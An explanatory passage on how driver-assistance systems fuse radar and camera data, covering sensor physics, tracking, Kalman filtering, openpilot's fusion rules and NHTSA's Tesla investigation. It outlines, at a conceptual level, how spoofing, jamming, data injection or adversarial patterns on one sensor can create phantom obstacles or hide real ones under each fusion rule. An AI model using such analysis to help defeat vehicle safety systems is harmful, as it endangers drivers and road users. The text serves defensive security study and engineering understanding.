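# Security of radar and camera fusion in driver-assistance systems

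## Why do collision-warning systems use both a radar and a camera?

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an imminent crash with something ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets, and slows the car to keep a gap behind slower traffic. All three need the distance to the lead vehicle (the vehicle ahead that they warn about or brake for) and the speed at which the gap is closing.

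Most carmakers use a radar and a camera together for collision warning. Sensor fusion combines their measurements into one estimate or decision. Engineers developed it to cope with fog, darkness and imperfect detectors. It is harder to determine whether fusion also helps when somebody deliberately manipulates a sensor.

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule with which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory, distinguishes AEB from forward-collision warning (FCW). An FCW system gives a visual, audible or tactile signal but does not apply the brakes. An AEB system includes such a warning, applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver presses the pedal too gently. The human is still driving with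 either system, and must supervise the road constantly and be ready to take over at any time, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary by the US accident investigator, the NTSB.

The timing of a warning depends largely on time to collision, the time until two objects would meet if both kept their present motion. A car 50 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has five seconds. Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* describes a typical sequence: a warning, sometimes a slight pre-charge of the brakes, then automatic braking if the driver does nothing and the risk becomes critical. Manufacturers have to balance the risk of braking too late to prevent a crash against the risk of braking for no reason, which startles the driver and can cause a different crash.

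The benefit is large even so. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which matched manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes, found that AEB cuts rear-end crashes in half. (PARTS is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety.)

### How a radar measures distance and speed

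A car's forward radar transmits radio waves, commonly near 77 GHz, and picks up the echoes. Radio waves travel about 300 million metres a second. For a car 50 m ahead the wave covers 100 m, out and back, so the echo returns after about 0.33 microseconds. In general the distance $R$ follows from the delay $\tau$ and the speed of light $c$:

$$R = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}$$

Automotive radars do not usually time a single sharp pulse. They use a method called frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW), which converts the delay into a frequency. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles, give the principle in brief. The radar transmits a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily. By the time the echo arrives, the outgoing tone has climbed a little further. The radar multiplies the two signals, and the product contains a "beat" at the difference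 between their frequencies. If the chirp climbs at a rate $S$, the beat frequency is

$$f_b = S\,\frac{2R}{c}$$

so twice the distance gives twice the beat. Take a round figure of 10 MHz of climb per microsecond: a car at 50 m then produces a beat of about 3.3 MHz, and a car at 100 m about 6.7 MHz. A Fourier transform, the standard calculation for separating a signal into its component frequencies, turns the mixed echoes of a whole road scene into a list of distances.

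The radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. For a closing speed $v$ and a transmitted frequency $f$, the shift is $2vf/c$, which for 10 m/s at 77 GHz is about 5 kHz. That is tiny next to a beat of several megahertz, and one chirp cannot separate the two effects well. The radar therefore sends a rapid series of chirps and compares the phase of the echo from one to the next. In 50 microseconds, a car closing at 10 m/s comes half a millimetre nearer. This shortens the round trip by one millimetre, roughly a quarter of the 3.9 mm wavelength, which is an easy phase change to detect. A second Fourier transform, taken across the series of chirps, gives the closing speed directly, so the radar doesn't have to calculate it from the change in distance over time.

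Radar is weak at measuring direction. It works out bearing from small phase differences between neighbouring receiving antennas, and Khan and colleagues note that the resulting angular resolution falls well short of a camera's. At a distance of 100 m, a one-degree error shifts a car's measured position sideways by about 1.7 m, around half the width of a motorway lane, which is enough to put it in the wrong lane. Many radars also give no usable height, so an overhead sign and a stopped car at the same distance can produce much the same report. Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation.

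### How a camera infers distance

A camera supplies an image, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures searches it for objects. For each object the network outputs a box around it, a label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Nothing in a single image records distance directly. One way for the software to estimate it is from the size of the box, using the geometry of a simple lens:

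$$h = \frac{f\,H}{Z}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the car in the image, $H$ its real height, $Z$ its distance and $f$ the focal length in pixels (not the radar's frequency). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high spans 30 pixels at 50 m and 15 pixels at 100 m.

If the network draws the box one pixel too short, the software measures 29 pixels at 50 m and computes a distance of 51.7 m, an error of about 2 m. At 100 m it measures 14 pixels and computes 107 m, an error of about 7 m. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error because the error per pixel grows with the square of the distance. A radar's range error does not inherently grow this way.

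The calculation also requires the software to know the car's height. If it assumes 1.5 m but the vehicle is a 1.8 m tall SUV 60 m away, the image again spans 30 pixels, and the software calculates a distance of 50 m. Real systems can use other cues, such as the point where the tyres meet the road, but these also require assumptions, such as a flat road.

A camera can estimate time to collision without knowing the car's real height. In the example, the car is 50 m away and closing at 10 m/s, so its image grows by about 6 pixels a second. Dividing the image's present height, 30 pixels, by that growth rate gives the correct answer of five seconds. This is one reason a warning system can work with a single camera. However, measurement noise makes the growth rate hard to estimate quickly. Over a tenth of a second the image grows by only 0.6 of a pixel, less than the error in the example above,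 so the software has to track the car over many frames to get a reliable estimate.

A stereo camera partly solves this problem by using two side-by-side lenses and computing distance from the small offset between their images, much as human eyes do at close range. The offset shrinks with distance, so the measurement is still less precise for faraway cars.

### Which weaknesses the pairing covers

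*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two sensors are combined because radar provides precise range and speed measurements that darkness, glare, rain and fog hardly affect, while the camera provides fine detail, colour, lane markings and the identity of objects.

| Condition or quantity | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
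| Distance | Direct, from the echo delay | Inferred; error grows steeply with distance |
| Closing speed | Direct, from the Doppler shift | Inferred from growth over many frames |
| Darkness | Little effect | Poor performance in low light |
| Fog and rain | Little effect | Loss of contrast and range |
| Glare from a low sun | No effect | Can wash out part of the image |
| Bearing and outline | Coarse | Fine |
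| Type of object | Little information | Main strength |
| Stationary objects | Hard to tell a stopped car from roadside metal | Can recognise a stopped car by its appearance |

Radar has difficulty identifying stopped vehicles, which accounts for a good deal of how collision-warning systems behave. To a car travelling at 30 m/s, everything fixed to the ground approaches at 30 m/s, including guard rails, sign gantries and drain covers, and so does a broken-down lorry. Doppler measurements separate moving objects from this stationary clutter very well, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but a stopped vehicle looks the same as the clutter. A radar working alone would have to treat many harmless echoes as hazards or else discount some real ones. A camera can resolve the ambiguity if it recognises the back of a lorry where the radar reports an echo.

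Track tests fit this division only loosely. For *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, drove eight small SUVs towards a pedestrian target in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. Their automatic emergency braking systems included ones with one camera, two cameras, a camera and a radar, and a radar alone. Some systems did much better than others, but no type of sensor did better than the rest. With only eight cars, from model years 2019 to 2022, the test cannot separate the effect of the sensor from that of the software, and a pedestrian reflects far less radio energy than a car does. Still, a list of a car's sensors is evidently a poor guide to what it will detect.

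Collision-warning systems also miss vehicles in ordinary traffic, when nobody is interfering. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* reports that the test cars gave a collision warning in about 9 of 10 approaches to a standard passenger-car target. The rate fell below 8 in 10 for a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of truck trailer, and to about 7 in 10 for motorcycles. The institute's researcher attributed the motorcycle result to their small size. Large vehicles ought to be easier to detect, but he said their dimensions appear to confuse the algorithms. The results of any experiment on deliberate attacks have to be compared with failure rates like these.

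### How many cars have both sensors

Collision warning went from an option to a near-standard feature within a decade. PARTS (2024) found forward collision warning on 12.8 percent of model year 2015 vehicles in its study set and on 94 percent of model year 2023 vehicles built by the end of July 2023. S&P Global (2025) estimated that 40 percent of cars sold worldwide in 2024 had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed at the same time under the driver's supervision, and projected that the share would reach 62 percent in 2032.

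Neither figure distinguishes cars by sensor, and the share of cars that pair a radar with a camera is much less certain than the share that have the functions. The closest official number is indirect and comes from NHTSA's cost estimate for its AEB rule. NHTSA first assumed that manufacturers could comply through software alone. After commenters objected, it added the price of a radar, as a second sensor, for five percent of the projected new fleet. This implies that the other 95 percent would already have the needed hardware, but the figure is a projection for a cost calculation, and in some models that hardware might be a second camera instead of a radar.

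MarkLines, an automotive information service that compared the cars on display at the Japan Mobility Show in late 2025, reports that forward sensing typically pairs a camera with a radar. AAA (2024), the American motoring association, describes this as a fairly recent shift from AEB systems that commonly relied on vision. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Rising Role of Radar in the Future of ADAS and Autonomous Driving* places radar adoption in China generally below that in North America, though it credits Huawei with more than 500,000 radar-equipped Level 2+ cars sold in 2024. It is a consultancy's market account, so these claims are less certain.

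The best-known exception is Tesla, which began removing the radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. Ulitskaya overstated the case in *Tesla Replaces Radar Sensors With Tesla Vision Camera System* by calling the combination of radar and camera "universal elsewhere" then, as the mixed sample in the IIHS pedestrian test shows. Subaru long built its EyeSight system around a pair of forward cameras. Mobileye, a large supplier of camera chips and software, claims in SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System* that one front camera is enough to pass the US government's AEB tests, where its competitors use at least two sensors.

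### Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

The argument for using two sensors assumes that their errors are independent. If each sensor misses a stopped car once in 100 encounters, for unrelated reasons, both miss it once in 10,000. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle would get all of that improvement, but also the false alarms of both sensors. A car that waits for both sensors to agree has very few false alarms but nearly twice as many misses as a car with one sensor. Fog, glare and radar clutter fit the assumption reasonably well because each mostly affects only one of the sensors.

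The assumption of independence need not hold during an attack. An attacker who wants to make a car brake, or keep it from braking, can choose the moment, repeat an attempt until it works, concentrate on whichever sensor the software relies on more, or interfere with both at once. The 1 in 10,000 figure does not measure this risk. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their experiments on research networks that fusion does not inherently guarantee robustness. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on automated vehicles' perception and found that most target a single sensor, with only a small number examining the fusion layer.

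Two terms describe what an attack achieves, and they correspond to the two errors that manufacturers already weigh against each other.

- A **phantom attack** makes the system perceive an object that is not there. The likely result is a false warning or needless braking, with a risk of being struck from behind.
- A **hiding attack** makes the system miss an object that is there, so that the warning or the braking never comes.

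If an attacker changes the measured distance to a real lead vehicle from 50 m to 100 m, the system still detects a car but may warn the driver too late.

Other terms describe the means.

- **Spoofing** is sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as a real one, for example a counterfeit radar echo with a delay that corresponds to a chosen distance.
- **Jamming** is overwhelming a sensor so that it cannot measure, with radio noise in the case of a radar or intense light in the case of a camera. It takes less precision than spoofing, but it is also easier to notice, since a sensor that suddenly delivers nothing usable looks like a broken one.
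- **False-data injection** is changing measurements after the sensor has made them and before the fusion step uses them. The attacker needs some access to the car's electronics or software. In exchange, the physics of echoes and lenses no longer limits what the false measurement can be.

Stickers and printed patterns can cause a neural network to misread an object. They belong to none of these categories because the camera records them accurately and the error arises in the recognition software. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and an attacker can use them to hide a real object or produce a phantom.

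## How are the two sets of measurements turned into one warning?

Each of these attacks enters at a particular point in the software between the sensors and the driver's warning. This section follows one lead vehicle through that software, a car 40 m ahead with the gap closing at 10 m/s. The software has to find the car in the output of both sensors, recognize that both detections are of the same car, combine the two sets of measurements, single the car out from everything else on the road, and compare its distance with a threshold.

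Suppliers keep secret most of the code that turns radar and camera measurements into a warning in production cars. When its cars still used radar, Tesla confirmed in written answers to a regulator that signals from the radar and the camera determine when to warn or brake. The regulator also asked about object recognition, "sensor fusion logic" and "track maturity", but the space for that answer is blank in the public copy.

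Two public implementations fill some of the gap. One is *Forward Collision Warning Using Sensor Fusion*, a worked example that runs on data recorded by a test car. It comes from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB. The other is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that owners add to their own cars. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, call it the only open-source production system of its kind and count more than 250 supported car models. Both may differ considerably from what a large supplier ships, but researchers have tested them and anyone can check how they work.

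### Two lists of objects

In the MathWorks example, each sensor does its own detection first. The camera system sends a list of classified objects ten times a second and lane boundary positions twenty times a second. The radar sends a list of unclassified objects twenty times a second. In a companion example, MathWorks' *Code Generation for Tracking and Sensor Fusion*, one frame of the recorded data contains 10 camera objects and 36 radar objects. The lead vehicle appears in both lists, under unrelated identification numbers.

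Many of the objects the radar reports are guard rails and signs, so the program filters them before fusion. It adds the car's own speed to each object's relative speed to get a speed over the ground, and treats anything slower than 1 m/s as stationary. It keeps every object in the car's own lane, plus moving objects within about 6 m of the lane's centre, and discards the rest. The lead vehicle easily meets these criteria, but a broken-down car meets them only if the program places it inside the lane, whose boundaries come from the camera. A bad estimate of the lane can therefore make the program discard a correct radar detection of a stopped car before fusion begins.

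### Association and gating

The program maintains a track for each known object, which is a running estimate of the object's position and speed. When new detections arrive, it predicts where each tracked object should be and looks for detections near that point, a step called association. The radar and camera detections of the lead vehicle only need to match the same track, not each other.

A difference in metres is a poor measure of "near", since a 3 m discrepancy is ordinary for a camera at this range and extraordinary for a radar. Trackers therefore usually scale the difference by the error they expect. For distance alone, the scaled difference is

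$$D = \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}}$$

where $y$ is the measured distance, $\hat{y}$ the predicted distance, $\sigma_p$ the typical error of the prediction and $\sigma_m$ the typical error of the sensor. The gate is the largest difference at which the tracker still accepts a measurement. Suppose the prediction is 40 m with an error of 0.5 m, and the gate is $D = 3$. A radar with an error of 0.5 m then has to report a distance between about 37.9 and 42.1 m. A camera with an error of 3 m can report anything between about 31 and 49 m. The less accurate the sensor, the further its measurements can stray before the gate rejects them.

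The MathWorks program sets its gate to 35 on a scaled measure of this kind (not metres), slightly looser than the default of 30. The accompanying advice is to raise the value if tracks miss detections that belong to them and lower it if they pick up detections from too far away, but no setting avoids both errors in all traffic.

Several detections may fall inside several gates. For example, a tracker may have tracks at 40 and 43 m and new detections at 41.8 and 44.5 m. The closest pair is the 43 m track and the 41.8 m detection, but matching them first leaves the 40 m track with a detection 4.5 m away. Many trackers instead use the set of pairs with the smallest total difference, which here matches 40 with 41.8 and 43 with 44.5.

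A detection that matches no track starts a new, tentative one. In the MathWorks example, the program confirms a track after two detections in three updates and deletes a confirmed track after five updates in a row without a detection. At twenty updates a second, the program moves an undetected track forward by prediction alone for a quarter of a second before deleting it. These settings allow both confirming detections to come from the same sensor, so two successive radar reports of an object can confirm a track even if the camera has never detected the object.

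### Weighting each sensor by its expected error

Once both detections belong to the track, the program has two values for each quantity and needs one. If the errors are independent and neither sensor is systematically off, the best weighted average gives each measurement a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance (the square of its typical error). For the camera and radar distances $d_c$ and $d_r$, with typical errors $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the fused distance is

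$$d = w\,d_c + (1-w)\,d_r, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}$$

and its own typical error is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}}$$

Suppose the camera's distance error at 40 m is 3 m and the radar's is 0.5 m. The inverse variances are 0.11 and 4, so the camera gets a weight of about 3 percent. The fused error is about 0.49 m, barely better than the radar's. If the camera measures 43 m and the radar measures 40 m, the fused distance is 40.08 m.

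The proportions reverse for sideways position. With an error of 0.2 m for the camera and 1 m for the radar, the inverse variances are 25 and 1, so the camera gets about 96 percent of the weight. For this car, the fused distance comes almost entirely from the radar and the fused sideways position almost entirely from the camera, so each sensor does little to check the other.

The weights depend on the errors the engineers assumed, which may differ from the real ones. The MathWorks code assigns both sensors the same variance, 2 m², for distance and for sideways position, so a camera detection counts as much as a radar detection. If the camera's real error were 3 m and the radar's were 0.5 m, this equal average would have an error of about 1.5 m, three times the radar's own error. The code is from a tutorial, and a supplier would presumably measure its sensors and tune the values.

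Fusion also assumes that neither sensor is systematically off. A camera that estimates distance by assuming a flat road, like the one in MathWorks' *Model Vision Sensor Detections*, can be wrong in the same direction in every frame where the road dips or climbs. Averaging more frames does not remove this error.

### The Kalman filter

The calculation so far used a single moment. A Kalman filter extends it over time by treating its own prediction as one more measurement with its own expected error. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, write out the filter for a warning system modelled on the MathWorks example, simplified to a single lead vehicle so that association drops out. The filter describes that vehicle by a state of six numbers:

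$$x_t = (d^1_t,\; v^1_t,\; a^1_t,\; d^2_t,\; v^2_t,\; a^2_t)$$

Here $t$ is the time step, and $d$, $v$ and $a$ are distance, velocity and acceleration relative to the measuring car. The superscript 1 marks the driving direction and 2 the sideways direction. A negative $v^1$ means the gap is closing.

Two equations state what the filter assumes about the world:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + \omega_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + \psi_t$$

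The state equation, on the left, describes motion. The matrix $A$ moves the state forward one step of $\Delta t$ seconds, assuming constant acceleration, so the new distance is $d + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2$ and the new velocity is $v + a\,\Delta t$. The random term $\omega_t$, with covariance matrix $\Omega$, represents whatever this model leaves out, such as the other driver braking harder.

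The measurement equation, on the right, describes the sensors. The vector $y_t$ holds eight numbers, which are the camera's and the radar's measurements of distance and velocity in both directions. Multiplying the state by the matrix $C$ gives the values that perfect sensors would report. The random term $\psi_t$ is the measurement error, and its covariance matrix $\Psi$ contains the assumed variances of both sensors.

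The filter then repeats two steps. Write $\hat{x}_t$ for the prediction made before the measurements of step $t$ arrive, $\bar{x}_t$ for the estimate after the filter has used them, and $\hat{\Sigma}_t$ and $\bar{\Sigma}_t$ for the covariance matrices that express the uncertainty of each. Ma and colleagues' equations, with the terms rearranged and the time labels simplified, begin with the correct step:

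$$H_t = \hat{\Sigma}_t C^\top (C \hat{\Sigma}_t C^\top + \Psi)^{-1}$$

$$\bar{x}_t = \hat{x}_t + H_t\,(y_t - C\hat{x}_t), \qquad \bar{\Sigma}_t = (I - H_t C)\,\hat{\Sigma}_t$$

The difference $y_t - C\hat{x}_t$ is the surprise, the gap between what the sensors reported and what the filter predicted. The matrix $H_t$, the gain, sets how far that surprise moves the estimate. It grows with the uncertainty of the prediction and shrinks with the assumed sensor error. $I$ is the identity matrix, $\top$ marks a transpose and $-1$ an inverse. The predict step prepares the next round:

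$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\bar{x}_t, \qquad \hat{\Sigma}_{t+1} = A\bar{\Sigma}_t A^\top + \Omega$$

For the car at 40 m, closing steadily at 10 m/s, the predicted distance 0.05 seconds later is 39.5 m. Suppose this prediction has an error of 0.4 m, the radar measures 39.9 m and the camera measures 42.5 m. For distance alone, the weights are about 60 percent for the prediction, 39 percent for the radar and 1 percent for the camera, which gives a corrected distance of 39.7 m. The filter also adjusts the velocity, because the covariance matrix links it to distance. A car that is repeatedly measured further away than predicted is probably closing more slowly than estimated.

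Ma and colleagues note that the covariances do not depend on the measurements, so the filter's designer could compute them all in advance. The designer could then compute the gain in advance too. Unless the gate rejects it, a measurement far from the filter's prediction gets the same weight as one close to it, and so moves the estimate further.

### Choosing the lead vehicle and deciding to warn

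The program then selects the confirmed track that the warning should be about. MathWorks calls this track the most important object and defines it as the nearest confirmed track ahead in the car's own lane. The program checks whether a track is in the lane by comparing the track's sideways position with the camera's lane boundaries. If the camera reports no valid boundaries, the program uses the last valid ones.

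The program then compares the distance to that object with a threshold, which MathWorks takes from a test protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme:

$$d^* = 1.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{0.8\,g}$$

In this formula $v$ is the closing speed as a positive number and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance the gap shrinks during the 1.2 seconds the rule allows for the driver to start braking. The second is the distance needed to bring the closing speed to zero by braking at 0.4 $g$, which is firm but far from an emergency stop. The output is green if the gap is steady or growing, yellow if it is shrinking but longer than $d^*$, and red, the warning, if it is shrinking and is $d^*$ or less.

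| Closing speed | Driver's delay | Braking | Threshold $d^*$ | Time to collision at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.0 m | 3.2 m | 9.2 m | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s | 12.0 m | 12.8 m | 24.8 m | 2.5 s |
| 20 m/s | 24.0 m | 51.0 m | 75.0 m | 3.8 s |
| 30 m/s | 36.0 m | 114.8 m | 150.8 m | 5.0 s |

The car at 40 m therefore produces a yellow output, then a red one about 1.5 seconds later if neither driver does anything. The closing speed matters more here than the distance. A fused distance that is half a metre too long delays the warning by 0.05 seconds. A fused closing speed of 8 m/s instead of the true 10 m/s lowers the threshold to 17.8 m and delays the warning by 0.7 seconds, a large part of the 2.5 seconds available.

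Production systems add their own conditions. Tesla told the regulator that drivers could set the warning to early, medium or late, or turn it off. It also said that the system disables itself when it determines that the driver may be steering or braking to avoid the crash.

### How openpilot matches a camera detection to a radar track

openpilot, at least in version 0.8.5, did not average the two sensors at all. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, set out its default logic, which was a short series of rules. The camera software supplies possible lead vehicles, each with a distance, a sideways position, a relative speed and a confidence. The radar supplies tracks with the same quantities but no confidence. The rules run in this order:

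1. If the car is moving slower than 4 m/s and a radar track is close ahead, use the closest radar track.
2. Otherwise, if no camera detection has a confidence above 50 percent, report that there is no lead vehicle.
3. If a camera detection passes and some radar track matches it, use the best-matching radar track.
4. If no radar track matches, use the camera's own estimate.

For the car at 40 m, the camera detects a lead vehicle and roughly locates it, the matching rule finds the radar track that fits, and the speed control uses the radar's distance and speed without blending them with the camera's estimates. Above walking and parking speeds, a radar track has no effect unless the camera has already found a car. *Radar Tracks*, part of the documentation for sunnypilot, a system derived from openpilot, describes the same policy, though its only source is a remark in a community chat. comma.ai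 revises its software often, so later versions may differ.

Zhong and colleagues looked for situations in which such logic causes a crash without an attacker. They ran openpilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, with six other vehicles on the road, and used an evolutionary search to find traffic that led to a collision. They then repeated each crash, but for the last 2.5 seconds they made the fusion step pass on whichever sensor's output was closer to the truth. If this prevented the collision, they attributed the original crash to the fusion logic. They found more than 150 such crashes.

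In one case, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 m ahead. The radar measured 3.9 m, which was accurate enough to act on. The camera software placed its best candidate at 11.8 m with a confidence of only 13.5 percent, so under the second rule the system reported an empty road, and the car hit the cyclist. In another case, the camera software's confidence that a car was blocking the road was 49.9 percent, just under the limit, so the system again did not use an accurate radar track.

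The matching rule caused a different kind of crash. The camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, and the estimate happened to match a vehicle in the next lane more closely. openpilot used that vehicle's radar track, which was accurate but belonged to the wrong object, and slowed down too gently. When a system selects a radar track by its similarity to a camera estimate, precise radar measurements cannot correct an error in that estimate.

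The researchers also put a version of the MathWorks logic into openpilot. It blends the sensors' data and doesn't need the camera to confirm each object. The search found 52 distinct failures with it, against 130 with openpilot's default rules. Some of the remaining failures involved cars cutting in. The radar tracked one such car accurately, but the car was not yet inside the lane, so the program instead used a camera estimate that put it too far away. Zhong and colleagues modified the logic to consider vehicles drifting towards the car's lane. Replaying the recorded crashes with this change avoided 110 of the 130 under the default rules and 27 of the 52 under the MathWorks version. These counts are weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen on a road, since the search deliberately looked for them and the researchers had to build the simulated radar themselves. The results do show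 that the rules for combining the sensors can cause a crash even when one sensor is right.

### Fusing objects or fusing sensor data

The methods described so far all use object-level fusion, in which each sensor's software identifies objects and a separate step combines them. Zhong and colleagues report that open-source driving systems widely use this approach because it is simple. The alternative is to combine the data earlier, either as raw measurements or as features, the intermediate patterns that a neural network extracts before it has identified any object. A learned fusion network does this with a single network trained on labelled examples of camera and radar data together. It can use evidence that object-level fusion discards, such as a faint radar echo in the same place as a shape the camera software would have scored at 40 percent. It also need not contain an explicit gate, an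 assumed variance or a 50 percent limit that an engineer could read or adjust. Each sensor's influence on the result depends on the training data and can change from scene to scene, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

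## What does a production car do when radar and camera disagree?

Suppose the camera reports a stopped car 40 m ahead, but the radar reports nothing distinguishable from roadside metal. The software can't take a weighted average because it has only one distance, so it needs a rule for whether to act at all. At the two extremes, the car could act only if both sensors report the object (the agreement rule) or even if just one does (the either-sensor rule).

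### What each rule costs

Assume that each sensor misses 5 percent of real obstacles ($m = 0.05$), reports a false one in 1 percent of cases where the road is clear ($f = 0.01$), and errs independently of the other. Under the agreement rule, the car misses an obstacle if at least one sensor misses it, and makes a false report only if both sensors err together:

$$\text{misses} = 1-(1-m)^2 = 9.75\%, \qquad \text{false reports} = f^2 = 0.01\%$$

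Under the either-sensor rule the two formulas change places:

$$\text{misses} = m^2 = 0.25\%, \qquad \text{false reports} = 1-(1-f)^2 = 1.99\%$$

At these rates, the either-sensor rule avoids nearly all the misses but adds about two false reports per hundred decisions on a clear road, and a clear road is far more common than an obstacle. Suppose a car makes a million decisions, 100 of which involve a real obstacle. With the agreement rule, it misses about 10 of the 100 obstacles and brakes for nothing about 100 times. With the either-sensor rule, it probably misses none but brakes for nothing almost 20,000 times. These numbers are only illustrative, because real systems check an object over many frames. The imbalance still gives designers a strong reason to require agreement before hard braking.

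An attacker replaces one of these chances with a certainty. If the attacker can make one sensor miss an object, or report one that is not there, the outcome depends on the rule and on the other sensor's ordinary error rate:

| | Agreement rule | Either-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle missed, no attack | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Real obstacle missed, one sensor deceived | 100% | 5% |
| False report, no attack | 0.01% | 1.99% |
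| False report, one sensor deceived | 1% | 100% |

An attacker who deceives one sensor can hide an object under the agreement rule or create a phantom under the either-sensor rule. Even where a rule resists an attack, it gives less protection than its error rate without an attack suggests. For example, the agreement rule's false reports rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 when the attacker controls one sensor, and an attacker who can try on 69 separate occasions has an even chance of creating at least one phantom.

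More elaborate rules have the same problem. Any rule that decides from the two sensors' current reports must handle the case where the camera reports an object with full confidence and the radar reports nothing. If the car brakes, an attacker can create a phantom object by deceiving only the camera. If it does not brake, an attacker can hide a real object by suppressing only the radar's report, however clearly the camera detects the object. The same argument applies when the radar reports an object and the camera does not. A designer can make the car brake in one case but not the other, which amounts to letting one sensor decide. Above walking and parking speeds, openpilot's default logic, described earlier, comes close to letting the camera decide. Deceiving the camera is then enough for either kind of attack, while a false radar track can distort the distance to a lead vehicle but cannot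 create a phantom one.

A weighted rule can let the car brake when the sensors only partly agree. Suppose each sensor gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and the car brakes if the average reaches 0.6. If one sensor reports a phantom obstacle with full confidence and the other reports nothing, the average is only 0.5 and the car does not brake. But a confidence of 0.2 from the other sensor is enough to trigger braking, and stray clutter might supply that much. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.5, either sensor can trigger the brakes alone.

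Rules can also depend on the class of object. A designer might require both sensors to agree on vehicles but let the camera act alone for pedestrians, who reflect little radar energy. An attacker would then show the camera a phantom pedestrian. Designers can reduce the harm of a wrong decision by grading the response. For example, the car could warn the driver when only one sensor detects an object and brake hard only when both do. This makes a phantom less dangerous, but if an attack stops the radar from detecting a real obstacle, the driver gets only a warning where the car would otherwise have braked.

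### Tesla's agreement rule in 2016

Carmakers seldom disclose which of these policies they use. The clearest official statement about a production car followed a fatal crash. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car neither warned the driver nor braked. NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007, which covered 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016, and sent Tesla a list of questions.

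The public copy of Tesla's answers omits the fusion logic but describes what happened when the car detected that a sensor was impaired. If dirt or weather reduced the view of the camera or the radar, adaptive cruise control switched off, with a chime and a message naming the sensor. If a recoverable fault, which Tesla attributed mostly to environmental conditions, made automatic braking unavailable, the driver was not notified, so a driver who wasn't using cruise control could lose automatic braking without knowing it. It is unknown whether the car would have classified deliberate jamming as this kind of fault.

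According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the investigation, Tesla's automatic emergency braking "requires agreement from both sensor systems to initiate automatic braking". NHTSA did not specify whether a forward collision warning also needed both sensors, or whether cruise control did when it slowed for a car ahead.

NHTSA's explanation of the Florida crash suggests that this rule, which requires both sensors to agree, was not to blame. The camera's image-processing chip, made by Mobileye, classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of pictures of vehicles' rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not among its targets. The radar system looked for vehicles moving along the same line as the car, and the trailer was moving across that line. On this account, neither system would have treated the trailer as a target, so a rule that let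 either sensor act alone would not have helped.

Tesla was typical in this respect. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers, and none had designed their AEB to brake for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. The agency found no defect and closed the case in January 2017.

NHTSA's engineers also tested a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 against dummy vehicles on a test track. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) found the two cars largely comparable. Both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing or turning across its path. In some rear-end tests, the Tesla's emergency braking did not activate. The engineers recorded the sun's angle for some of the tests, and in one they noted that the target had no shadow on one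 side. These details would matter in a system where the camera can veto braking, but they do not prove that the camera did so in these tests.

### Acting on radar alone

Four months before NHTSA closed its investigation, Tesla announced that it intended to drop the requirement that the camera confirm what the radar detected before the system could act. *Upgrading Autopilot* (Tesla, 2016), a post about version 8 of the software, described the radar fitted since October 2014 as a supplementary sensor and proposed to make it a primary one. Fortune (2016) reported that the change could help prevent crashes like the one in Florida.

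The post explains why false alarms make this hard. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dish-shaped metal surface also amplifies the echo, so a discarded drink can may look like a large obstacle if its concave base faces the car. People are partly translucent to radar, and wood and painted plastic are almost transparent. Overhead signs and bridges were the worst problem. Where the road rises towards a sign or dips under a bridge, the structure can seem to be in the car's path, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake.

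Tesla proposed to replace the camera's vote with other evidence:

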